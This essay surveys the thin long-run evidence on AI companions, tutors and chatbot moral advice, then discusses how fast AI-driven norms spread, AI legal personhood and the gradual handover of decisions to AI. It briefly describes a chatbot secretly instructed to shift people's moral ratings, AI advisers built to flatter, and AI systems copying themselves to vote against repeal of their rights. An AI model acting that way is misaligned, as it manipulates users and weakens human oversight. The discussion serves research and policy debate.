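Researchers can study life with AI directly instead of simulating it, because many people already use it. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By June 2025, 34% of American adults and 58% of those under 30 had tried it, according to a Pew survey quoted in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Can a chatbot make you feel less lonely?* (2026). By the end of 2026, even its first users had had it for only about four years, so no study of its effects could have lasted longer.

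AI companions are chatbots that people treat as friends, partners or confidants. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used one, and more than half did so at least a few times a month. The number of children who learn from AI tutors is harder to estimate, because schools may give whole classes access to a tutor that most students barely use. Nobody seems to have surveyed how many people ask AI for moral advice, but *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) says that people increasingly consult chatbots about everyday decisions, and puts ChatGPT's audience at 900 million people a week.

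Controlled studies of these practices have been short. The longest study of companions seems to be a five-month trial in China, which Hedrih (2025) describes in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested a tutor over two school years. Teng and colleagues' experiment on moral judgments lasted about two weeks.

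| Practice | How widely people use it | Longest controlled study |
|---|---|---|
| AI companions | About 75% of US teenagers had tried one by 2025, in the survey that Zhang and colleagues cite | 5 months, 120 students, described by Hedrih |
| AI tutors | No survey figure; 96% of students in the trial by Oreopoulos and Low tried theirs at least once | 2 school years, 18 schools, by Oreopoulos and Low |
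| Moral advice from AI | No survey figure; 34% of US adults had tried ChatGPT for any purpose by June 2025, as University of Colorado Boulder reports | 14 to 16 days, 53 people, by Teng and colleagues |

The lack of long-run data is not evidence that any of these practices is harmful. Nobody had 20 years of data on the kibbutzim's group day care when it began, and it turned out well. Weak studies can also make a technology look worse than it is. In *From social media to artificial intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) argue that research on how the internet affects young people's mental health has had consistent shortcomings, and that researchers should fix them before they run many similar studies on AI.

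### Chatbots as company

Most trials of chatbots as companions have lasted only a few weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly varied whether people typed or talked, how engaging the chatbot's voice was, and whether the conversations were personal. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. None of the variations made a significant difference to these measures.

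Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. But the trial did not randomly assign how much people used it, and loneliness may have led some of them to use it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the results also can't show how participants would have fared without one.

Other researchers did include a comparison group without a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent 21 days either talking to Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the app had no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

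UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Some texted another student every day, some talked to a supportive chatbot, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely.

The five-month trial, of 120 college students with severe loneliness, had a more favourable result. One group followed a detailed plan of conversations with Replika, while the other had counselling services and mental health events. The Replika group was less lonely and less socially anxious after one, three and five months. Hedrih points out that the students rated their own loneliness and probably knew which group the researchers expected to improve. The plan may also have contributed to the result, because it had students regularly describe their feelings and complete psychological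 assessments, which sounds closer to a course of therapy than to the way most people use a companion.

For periods longer than five months, researchers have had to follow people who chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports on more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. When people used social chatbots more, they later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The researchers describe these analyses as exploratory.

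Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it most intensively at the start tended to remain heavy users, and heavier use at the second survey was associated with lower well-being. Through this link, a user one standard deviation above average in intensity at the start would score only about 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being a year later.

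The researchers think that chatbots were taking the place of human company. In the second survey, each extra standard deviation of intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less time spent with people in person, and each standard deviation of that time went with well-being about 0.14 higher. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through human company:

0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations of well-being

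But Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey, along with chatbot use and well-being, so their figures would look much the same if people had lost touch with their friends before turning to a chatbot. About 63% of the original users did not take the second survey, mostly because they had left the website where they were recruited. Those who returned had been lighter users at the start and had reported lower well-being. The researchers adjusted for these differences but could not adjust for any they hadn't measured.

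Both year-long studies followed adults, but the highest usage figure is for teenagers. A 15-year-old who started talking to an AI companion in 2025 will turn 30 in 2040. Researchers could not learn until around then whether the habit affects close adult relationships, as warmth in the childhood home seems to. Zhang and colleagues raise the possibility that friends are affected too, because they lose a user's company when the user spends an evening with a chatbot. A trial that compared only users with non-users would not detect any such effect.

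### Tutors in the classroom

AI tutors are easier to test than AI companions, because schools can assign whole classes at random and already measure what students learn. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 maths classrooms. The researchers asked teachers in half of the classrooms to use the tutoring mode of Google's Gemini chatbot in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, which was meant to total 12 hours.

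Students in those classrooms finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead of the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The figure is so large for eight weeks because the conversion implies that students there normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations in a year. Google was testing its own product, although it had registered the trial in advance.

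The American trial by Oreopoulos and Low found a much smaller effect. It took place in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where low-performing students practised maths on the Khan Academy website during daily remedial sessions. The site's AI tutor, Khanmigo, could coach them but would not give them the answers. Students in the programme gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as students usually gain from Khan Academy without AI.

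One explanation is that students seldom asked Khanmigo for help. Nearly all tried it, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could use the tool as a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way". LA School Report also describes low use of another AI tutoring programme. Students were supposed to use it for an hour a week, but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another.

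The effect was probably larger in Sierra Leone mainly because teachers there made the tutor part of the lesson. Google says that in over 90% of conversations the students were trying to understand a concept and not just get an answer. The difference may also be due to the Tennessee students being in remedial sessions because they were already behind, or to a new tool holding a class's attention for eight weeks but not for two years. The Tennessee trial also can't separate the tutor's effect from that of the extra maths practice, because the plan was to give every student in the programme access to Khanmigo, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *AI-Powered Tutoring*.

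Neither trial can show how having an AI tutor throughout their schooling affects children. They might get better at asking questions, or worse at persisting with a hard problem when no help is available, and a maths test after eight weeks would measure neither well. Early results can also reverse, as they did for Tennessee's preschool programme, which looked successful at the end of its first year but harmful by sixth grade.

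### Five minutes of moral advice

Teng and colleagues recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of about 23. Each read eight short scenarios, including one about a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. They rated each scenario from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the same scenario again.

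For four of the scenarios, the researchers had secretly told the chatbot to change the person's mind. If the person's first rating was above 5, the chatbot raised mitigating factors, such as pressure on the wrongdoer. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot pointed to things like foreseeable harm. For the other four scenarios, it discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios again.

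People's ratings moved toward the side the chatbot argued for. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though only 26 of the 47 people had such a scenario. The further changes over the two weeks were too small to distinguish from chance, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the shift lasted than that it grew. Ratings of the other scenarios did not change significantly.

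How much of the effect lasted is also uncertain. People who give an extreme rating often give a milder one the next time anyway, and this chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so the two causes are hard to separate. Teng and colleagues therefore looked at the scenarios the chatbot had not discussed. Ratings of these did not change during the session, which is good evidence that the conversations had an immediate effect. But by the follow-up, ratings of the undiscussed scenarios that people had first rated above 5 had also fallen, so some of the lasting shift towards leniency might have happened without the conversations.

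The study also lacked a chatbot that discussed the scenarios without taking a side, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the teacher and the ruler for five minutes instead of about cats. Participants found the persuasive chatbot as likeable and convincing as the other one, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants didn't notice the persuasion. That is weak evidence, since people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person.

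The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, and they chose scenarios that an earlier group had rated near the middle of the scale, where opinions had room to move either way. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary chatbots change people's deepest convictions. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoer shifted much less consistently.

The results provide even less evidence about whether AI gives good moral advice. The same chatbot made people stricter about some scenarios and more lenient about others, so its success in persuading them is no sign that their new judgments were better. Their confidence in those judgments would also be weak evidence, for the same reason that a generation's approval of its own upbringing is. To find out whether the advice was good, researchers would need to know what people did with it. If a chatbot persuades a woman to forgive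 her brother, researchers would have to ask both siblings years later how it turned out, and compare their answers with those of families who had asked a friend or nobody for advice.

### Models that change and comparison groups that shrink

A study long enough to answer such questions would outlast the chatbot it began with. Hedrih's report on the five-month Replika trial appeared in October 2025, but the app used GPT-3, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2020. Zhang and colleagues ran their surveys from September 2024 to May 2026 and could not find out whether Character.AI had changed its models or moderation rules during that time.

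Users may notice such changes even when researchers don't. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025) begins with a woman whose chatbot friend became "oddly forgetful and shallow" for a while, until someone fixed it. A researcher who interviewed her before and after the change would have been studying her use of a chatbot that behaved quite differently each time. Klenk warns that well-supported claims can go out of date as models change, and that AI systems may become entrenched before anyone has examined them properly.

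A study can remain useful after the model it tested is replaced. If AI companions affect people mainly by taking up their evenings, a finding from 2026 may still hold for a later model, and the effect may grow if people enjoy the new companion more. If the harm comes from bad advice, a better model could remove it. Long studies will therefore be more useful if researchers record how an effect comes about (by tracking hours spent with friends, for example) as well as whether it occurs. Even then, predictions from early results depend on the same causes continuing to have the same effects, and a new model can change that too.

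As a practice spreads, it also becomes harder to find people to compare its users with. If three-quarters of teenagers have tried an AI companion, the remaining quarter may have stricter parents, less money or more friends, and any of these could explain a difference in how the two groups turn out.

Random assignment doesn't fully solve the problem, because people in the comparison group can download the same app. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* reports that researchers in one earlier chatbot study told the comparison group to use AI and the internet as usual. Suppose using a companion chatbot lowers a well-being score by 5 points, everyone assigned to use one does so, and 60% of the comparison group uses one anyway. The comparison group's average falls by 3 points, so the trial shows a difference of only 2. If 90% used one, the difference would be half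 a point, which few trials could detect, even though the effect on each user would still be 5 points.

If some states or school districts restricted AI companions for children several years before others, the differences in timing could help, as they did with divorce laws.

### Whether AI makes people more alike

Mill would also have worried that people who all consult the same few systems may come to think and write alike. Language models' answers vary less than people's opinions. Teng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which writing assistants with a built-in bias shifted people's attitudes to social issues, even when the researchers had warned them about the bias. If millions of people used an assistant with the same bias, it would presumably push them all the same way.

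In the Hong Kong experiment, opinions converged in one sense. Over the two weeks, the average gap between the scenarios people had first judged harshly and those they had first judged mildly shrank from 4.3 points to 2.3. But Teng and colleagues had told the chatbot to push towards the middle, and the gap is between scenarios, not between people. The result shows how a chatbot could narrow the range of opinion if someone designed it to.

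Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, expect AI to coordinate culture in unprecedented ways. However, they also describe experiments in which large groups that had no contact with one another invented categories from scratch and ended up with surprisingly similar ones. If people can converge without AI, researchers who find that essays or opinions have become more alike since 2022 can't simply attribute this to chatbots. They need to compare chatbot users with people who don't use chatbots, and that second group is shrinking.

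The direct evidence on uniformity is therefore limited, and most of the concern rests on argument. Guilbeault and colleagues give a reason why this evidence may be hard to improve. The models that researchers use to describe a culture now also change it, so a model can describe people's current opinions more precisely while becoming worse at predicting how those opinions will change.

### Getting evidence sooner

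Part of the delay comes from how societies organise research, and they could shorten that part. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) begins with the case of Molly Russell, who died by suicide in 2017 at age 14. A London inquest attributed her death to depression and "the negative effects of online content", yet scientists were still debating whether and how digital technologies harm people.

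According to the University of Cambridge's summary, Orben and Matias blame a cycle in which technology companies underfund safety research and leave it to independent scientists, who lack money and data. These scientists can't produce good causal evidence in time, which makes it harder for governments to regulate and gives companies even less reason to pay for research. Matias says some executives have allegedly refused to put substantial money into safety research without causal evidence, which they also declined to fund. Products can change every week and adapt to each user, so a study may be out of date before it ends.

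They propose several remedies:

- Public registries would let people report harms from digital technology, as they already report polluted waterways, and existing records such as death registers would note when AI was involved.
- Panels of experts, affected people or members of the public would decide how much evidence is enough to start testing a safer design. They would ask for less if a company obstructed research and was not open about its own safety tests.
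- Researchers would test possible remedies while they were still gathering evidence of harm, instead of afterwards.
- An independent body would rank products by their potential for harm, as already happens with chemicals, to encourage companies to develop safer ones.

Testing remedies early may be the most useful of these because it also produces evidence. If a company randomly gave half of its users a companion that encouraged them to see their friends, and those users became less lonely than the other half, researchers would learn about both the original design and the new one. The trial wouldn't need a group without chatbots, so it would still work after nearly everyone had started using them.

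Registries work best for harms whose cause the person can identify, as when a chatbot gives dangerous advice. A thousand such reports would justify an investigation, but wouldn't show how common the harm was among hundreds of millions of users, or how many others the chatbot had helped. A man who has few friends at 40 is unlikely to report the AI companion he talked to at 15, since he can't know how his life would have gone without it.

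To measure slow effects like that one, researchers would have to start keeping records now. A study could note which systems and versions each child uses, and for how long, and then follow the children into adulthood. The most valuable records would come from places where many children still do not use AI companions. Orben and Matias's remedies would do little to speed up the results, because a study that enrolled 10-year-olds in 2027 could not report on them as 40-year-olds until 2057.

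## Whether AI would bring new norms faster than they can be judged

A study that reports in 2057 may describe a way of life that disappeared decades earlier, if William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are right about AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Their case rests on two growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. AI research effort, on the trends they extrapolate, would still be growing at least 25-fold a year when it drew level with the human total. One year later, the two together would come to:

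(1.05 + 25) / 2 ≈ 13 times as much research effort as before

They don't expect every field to speed up equally. Mathematics and computer science could advance much faster because researchers there can work by reasoning and simulation, while drug development has to wait for experiments. MacAskill said in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that an ideal trial of how early diet affects lifespan would still take 70 years. Testing a new way of bringing up children is slow for the same reason.

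MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "asymmetric acceleration" for technology speeding up while human thought, learning and institutions do not. They compare it to living through all the technological change of 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been far riskier. AI advisers might help, but institutions usually learn by trial and error, which "on the timescale of human lifetimes will be too slow".

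### Five norms before the first verdict

Suppose the important results of a norm take 25 years to appear. A society that replaces its norm every 50 years learns how each one turned out while people still live by it, with 25 years left to correct it. A society that replaces its norm every 5 years adopts new ones in years 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, all before it knows how the first turned out:

norms adopted before the first verdict = 25 / 5 = 5

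The results will also be harder to interpret, because someone born in year 0 will have lived under five norms by the age of 25, and any of them could be the cause of her troubles. Researchers can sometimes learn from a short exposure. Some four decades after Sweden's beer policy of 1967–68, for example, they looked for its effects. But other effects build up over many years under the same norm, and nobody in this society would live under any norm for more than five years.

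The example assumes that norms change in step with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine this at one point, with 30 newly independent states forming within a year. But asymmetric acceleration suggests that norms would lag behind technology, because they change through conversation, imitation and disapproval, which are hard to speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a "pacing problem", in which digital technologies already develop faster than the laws and social norms that govern them. If that continues, the more common mistake may be keeping old norms too long.

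Evidence about a norm can go out of date even when the norm stays the same. Many parents let teenagers choose their own friends, and people have a good idea of how that turns out when the friends are human. That experience is a poor guide to how the same rule works when the friend is a chatbot. Rapid technological change can therefore interfere with moral learning even when norms change slowly. The obvious remedy is a new norm, but people would have to adopt it untested.

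### How fast people change their habits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that rapid progress in AI would change society as quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they expect the transformative effects to take decades. Companies have to turn a new method into products, people have to decide to use them, and organisations and laws may have to change before the products have much effect. Better models don't remove these limits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

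Much of the disagreement is about what to count. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) put the share of American employees who used AI at work at 40%, up from 20% two years earlier. The internet took about five years to spread that far. Narayanan's talk slides also give 40% for American adults, but estimate that AI use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (September 2026), Lambert still described AI as a "rounding error" in everyday life, and thought society was more resistant to change than in earlier technological revolutions.

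*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the case for rapid diffusion. Advocates of this view reply that the important change will come later, when far more capable systems might learn on the job and solve the problems that slow their own adoption. Figures about earlier systems can't show whether this would happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is convincing for norms that depend on organisations, such as who takes responsibility when a hospital makes a mistake. It is weaker for habits that people can take up alone. Teenagers can confide in a chatbot without an organisation's approval, and AI companions reached most American teenagers within about three years. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers. They also note that people once had years to adjust to a technology while its price fell,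 but now have to decide about each new ability as soon as a company releases it.

Even a change that takes decades can spread before its effects are known. If AI takes 30 years to transform how people raise children, and the full results take 60 years to appear, the new practices will be nearly universal 30 years before anyone knows those results. A slow spread would at least let researchers compare early adopters with late ones.

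Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is also conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says their framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Parts of this process have already begun. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude was writing 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. By September it was writing over 90% of the codebase, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Salvaggio also cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models made two years' worth of benchmark progress in one year.

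That is a doubling of progress at one laboratory, while a century of progress in a decade requires a tenfold speed-up across technology. It also measures what models can do, which may change much faster than how families live.

### What good advice could speed up

If AI could predict a norm's results accurately, people wouldn't have to wait for those results to judge it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to forecast better than the best human forecasters and to anticipate the effects of policies. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. They think such teams can already forecast nearly as well as the available data allow.

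Narayanan and Kapoor have some evidence for their doubts about predicting social change. In 2021, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described what he thought 2026 would look like. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong, and he conceded this. One person's record is a small sample, and a future AI system might do much better.

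People would still need a reason to trust an AI system's 25-year forecasts. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a system could earn trust by answering questions people can check, and that this trust might extend to harder questions. But, as with simulated societies, predicting the effects of past reforms well may be poor evidence that a system can forecast how children who grow up with AI companions will fare.

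AI advice could do more to reduce the time people waste once they have the evidence. The kibbutzim took decades to act on what parents already knew about the children's houses. Within days, an AI system could have collected the parents' complaints, compared kibbutzim and estimated the cost of enlarging the family homes, though the members would still have had to listen. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials often choose advisers for loyalty and ideological conformity, and that AI advisers could be built to flatter whoever consults them.

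If every government followed the same very good AI adviser, they might all adopt the same norm at once. Any mistake in the advice would then be hard to detect, because there would be no governments without the norm to compare them with.

### More norms, more verdicts

Trying norms faster could also mean finding good ones faster. Suppose that each new norm has an even chance of being good, and that the results again take 25 years. A society that waits for each verdict before trying another norm gets its first three in years 25, 50 and 75. A society that starts a new norm every 5 years gets them in years 25, 30 and 35. After three verdicts, the chance that at least one of the norms was good is the same for both:

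1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5%

The faster society gets there 40 years earlier. It also spends only five years under each bad norm, while the slower one spends 25.

This is a serious objection to the argument about speed, but it depends on favourable conditions. Researchers must be able to separate the effects of norms that followed one another closely in the same people's lives. Somebody must keep records, and the society must be able to go back to a norm it gave up 30 years before. That norm must also still suit the world. If technology is moving ten times as fast as it used to, by year 35 it has changed as much as it used to in 350 years.

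Societies also need to correct bad norms as fast as they adopt them, and often they don't. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes how informal disapproval made smoking in public places unacceptable well before comprehensive bans, but adds that unwritten norms more often have a lot of inertia and are very hard to change deliberately. Legislators have procedures for changing laws but may not use them. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last major international agreement on outer space stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. A person can download an AI companion in a minute, but a generation that regretted the habit would need to act together to change what had become normal.

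### Norms that changed without AI

The economist Robin Hanson thinks norms were changing too fast long before chatbots. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, he lists changes he has seen in his own life. Parents now give children far more attention, people marry after establishing themselves instead of before, religion and patriotism have declined, and acceptance of gay people has grown. He is shocked that no one seems to have been in charge of choosing these changes or evaluating them afterwards.

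Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that cultures used to evolve by natural selection. Three hundred years ago, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed reluctantly and faced war, famine and disease. When one adopted harmful norms, its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then, nations have absorbed those cultures, and a worldwide elite now shares much the same norms. Peace and wealth sustain failing cultures, while activists push for changes that are mostly unrelated to a culture's survival. Hanson calls the result cultural drift. Selection now works mainly through which groups have more children, and that takes centuries. Groups such as the Amish double in number every 20 years. At that rate, they would grow about 33,000-fold in 300 years.

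If Hanson is right, people had no careful system of moral learning for AI to end, but AI could still make an existing problem worse. If many norms already change before their slower results appear, any further speed-up leaves even less time to judge them. Narayanan and Kapoor would then have to show that AI will change norms no faster than cars, contraceptives and television did, not just that it won't change them overnight.

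Hanson probably overstates how uniform and unexamined modern norms are. Some countries ban parents from smacking their children, but most do not. Researchers have evaluated same-sex marriage, one of the clearest results of a change on his list, even though nobody planned it as an experiment. He also judges a culture by whether it will survive and spread, while moral learning, as this argument uses it, is about whether the culture is good to live in. A norm of high fertility could help a culture spread and still be judged bad by the women who lived under it.

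### Hard to foresee, then hard to undo

The replies leave a narrower worry about norms that take hold quickly and are difficult to reverse. David Collingridge described a similar problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time they can see the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can change cheaply if the choice turns out to be wrong, and he did not think better forecasts would solve the problem.

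Even if norms aren't replaced rapidly, a single norm can create the dilemma if it becomes entrenched before its results appear. If the norm is practically irreversible after 10 years and its results take 25, people can't judge it until 15 years after they could have reversed it, however long they go on living by it.

A society can shorten the wait for results or lengthen the time before a norm becomes entrenched. The second is often easier. For example, a kibbutz could have built family homes with room for children before knowing whether it would want to give up its children's houses. Giving them up later would then have cost less.

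### Legal standing for AI systems

The law may soon have to deal with AI systems that have no owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms somebody. They suggest borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court seize and sell a ship to pay a claim when its owner is out of reach. A court could similarly take an AI system's money or shut down its software. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious.

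Leibo and colleagues treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate. An AI system could be sued, for example, without having the right to vote. They judge each bundle by whether it solves a practical problem, and expect societies to keep revising it. This makes personhood look like a fairly safe experiment, since a legislature could withdraw a right that worked badly.

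Some rights would be much harder to withdraw than others. Property rights would be hard to withdraw after 20 years, because by then AI systems might own companies that employ people and lend to governments. A right to vote could be harder still. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that "one AI instance, one vote" would give the most power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest, and those systems could then vote against repeal. A rule that only made AI systems liable for damage would give fewer parties a reason to keep it.

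Attachment could also entrench a norm. Leibo and colleagues describe a community whose children have learned for generations from the same AI "elder", and ask whether they might come to see it as an ancestor. A court could still order someone to switch it off, but the community might experience this as a killing.

Denying AI systems rights could also be a terrible mistake, if some of them can suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that companies may train AI systems to prefer serving people and to deny having morally important feelings, whether or not they have them. Other systems may be designed to seem as human as possible. Either kind of system's answers about how it likes its treatment would therefore be poor evidence.

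### Handing over decisions

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much AI should decide. Mills (2026) reported the dispute for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), the Axios article described people at Anthropic who thought that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. The Straits Times reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI against losing "agency and control".

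Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Castro points out that the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate the question of whether AI should govern people from the question of whether it should do more of the work and decision-making that people do now.

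None of these three men publicly proposed that AI should rule, so a deliberate handover may be less likely than a gradual one. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how people might voluntarily give AI systems one function after another because the systems are more competent, until people have little influence left. Each step could be sensible and easy to reverse at the time.

Such a step might become irreversible. Suppose AI takes over a benefits office's decisions, and in the first year claimants wait less and win fewer appeals because the decisions are better. The office stops training caseworkers. If careers last 40 years and the staff are spread evenly across them, half of those who know how to do the work will have retired after 20 years, and all of them after 40. Some effects might appear only late, such as claimants no longer understanding the rules well enough to challenge them. By then,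 going back would mean training new caseworkers with no experienced ones left to teach them.

The office could avoid this by having people decide a random tenth of cases. It would give up some speed and accuracy, but it would keep a working alternative and a comparison group. In a related point about AI research, Narayanan argues in a note on Anthropic's figures that a human bottleneck is good because it helps people stay in control.

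### What it would cost to keep learning

Instead of trying norms one after another, societies could try them side by side. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill proposes a "morally exploratory world", in which better norms and institutions are more likely to win out over time. It would have many different cultures and political systems, free speech, and fairly free migration, so that people could compare ways of life and leave bad ones. In the earlier example, five places that each kept a different norm for 25 years would all have results in year 25. The chance that at least one norm was good would be:

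1 − (1/2)⁵ ≈ 97%

A society that changed its norm every five years would have only one verdict by then.

But on average half of those places would have spent 25 years under a bad norm, and the children who grew up there would not have chosen it. No place should keep an obvious wrong such as slavery going for the sake of comparison, so the variety needs limits. MacAskill also recognises that such a world has to fix some rules permanently, such as free speech, to keep other questions open. If one of those rules is mistaken, it will be especially hard to correct.

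Free migration can make a way of life look more successful than it is, because the people it suits worst have left. Hanson considers the opposite arrangement, many small, insular groups with deep cultural differences, but thinks it would be hard to enforce and would greatly damage innovation. People would also learn less from either arrangement if every community took its advice from the same AI model.

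An easier option is to introduce rules in stages or let them expire. In 1965, for example, the British Parliament suspended the death penalty for murder for five years. The old law would then have returned if both houses had not voted in 1969 to make the change permanent. Expiry dates put the burden on those who want to keep a rule rather than on those who want to end it. However, a five-year review can't show effects that take 25 years to appear, and legislators may renew a rule out of habit. People also need some rules to last, since a couple can't plan a marriage sensibly if the law on divorce may lapse every five years.

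Governments could instead time the reviews to when they expect results. A rule on children's use of AI companions might be reviewed after 2 years, to look for immediate harm, then when the first children it covers leave school, and again when they turn 30. This requires little beyond record-keeping and a commitment that later governments might not honour.

Introducing a rule in some places first creates a comparison group, but people elsewhere have to wait for any benefit. The rule may also change the opinions people use to judge it. Leibo and colleagues cite research that used the staggered legalisation of same-sex marriage in American states to show that the laws themselves changed attitudes. Growing approval in the first places to adopt a norm is therefore weaker evidence in the norm's favour than it seems.

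Societies could also let reversible changes go ahead and delay only the irreversible ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems, at least for a time, because whoever arrived first might keep them forever. By their estimate, probes would take up to 30 billion years to reach most of the galaxies within range, so a 50-year delay for discussion would make little difference. Narayanan proposes targeting the closed loop in which AI improves itself without human involvement, which he thinks would be easier to regulate than superintelligence in general.

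Delay does much more harm when someone is suffering in the meantime. If AI systems can suffer, waiting 25 years to give them the right to leave a painful task could be far worse than postponing a journey to the stars, just as delaying reform harmed women in violent marriages. A government could give them that protection early and hold back rights to vote or own property, which would be harder to withdraw. It would still have to guess which rights would be hard to withdraw, and the Collingridge dilemma applies to that guess too.

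MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects progress to be too fast and recommends slowing the intelligence explosion. He thought economic growth of around 10% a year might be a good rate. He and Moorhouse suggest mandatory safety tests before companies release new models, and a large enough lead for the leading country to slow down and still stay ahead. They also suggest speeding up some AI research now, so that the later peak in the rate of progress is lower.

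Slowing everything would give people more time to judge norms that nobody had thought to call irreversible. It would also delay new medicines for people who are ill now, and countries that refused to slow down could gain power over those that did. Even 10% annual growth would double the size of the economy about every seven years, so a child born at the start would turn 30 in an economy about 17 times as large.
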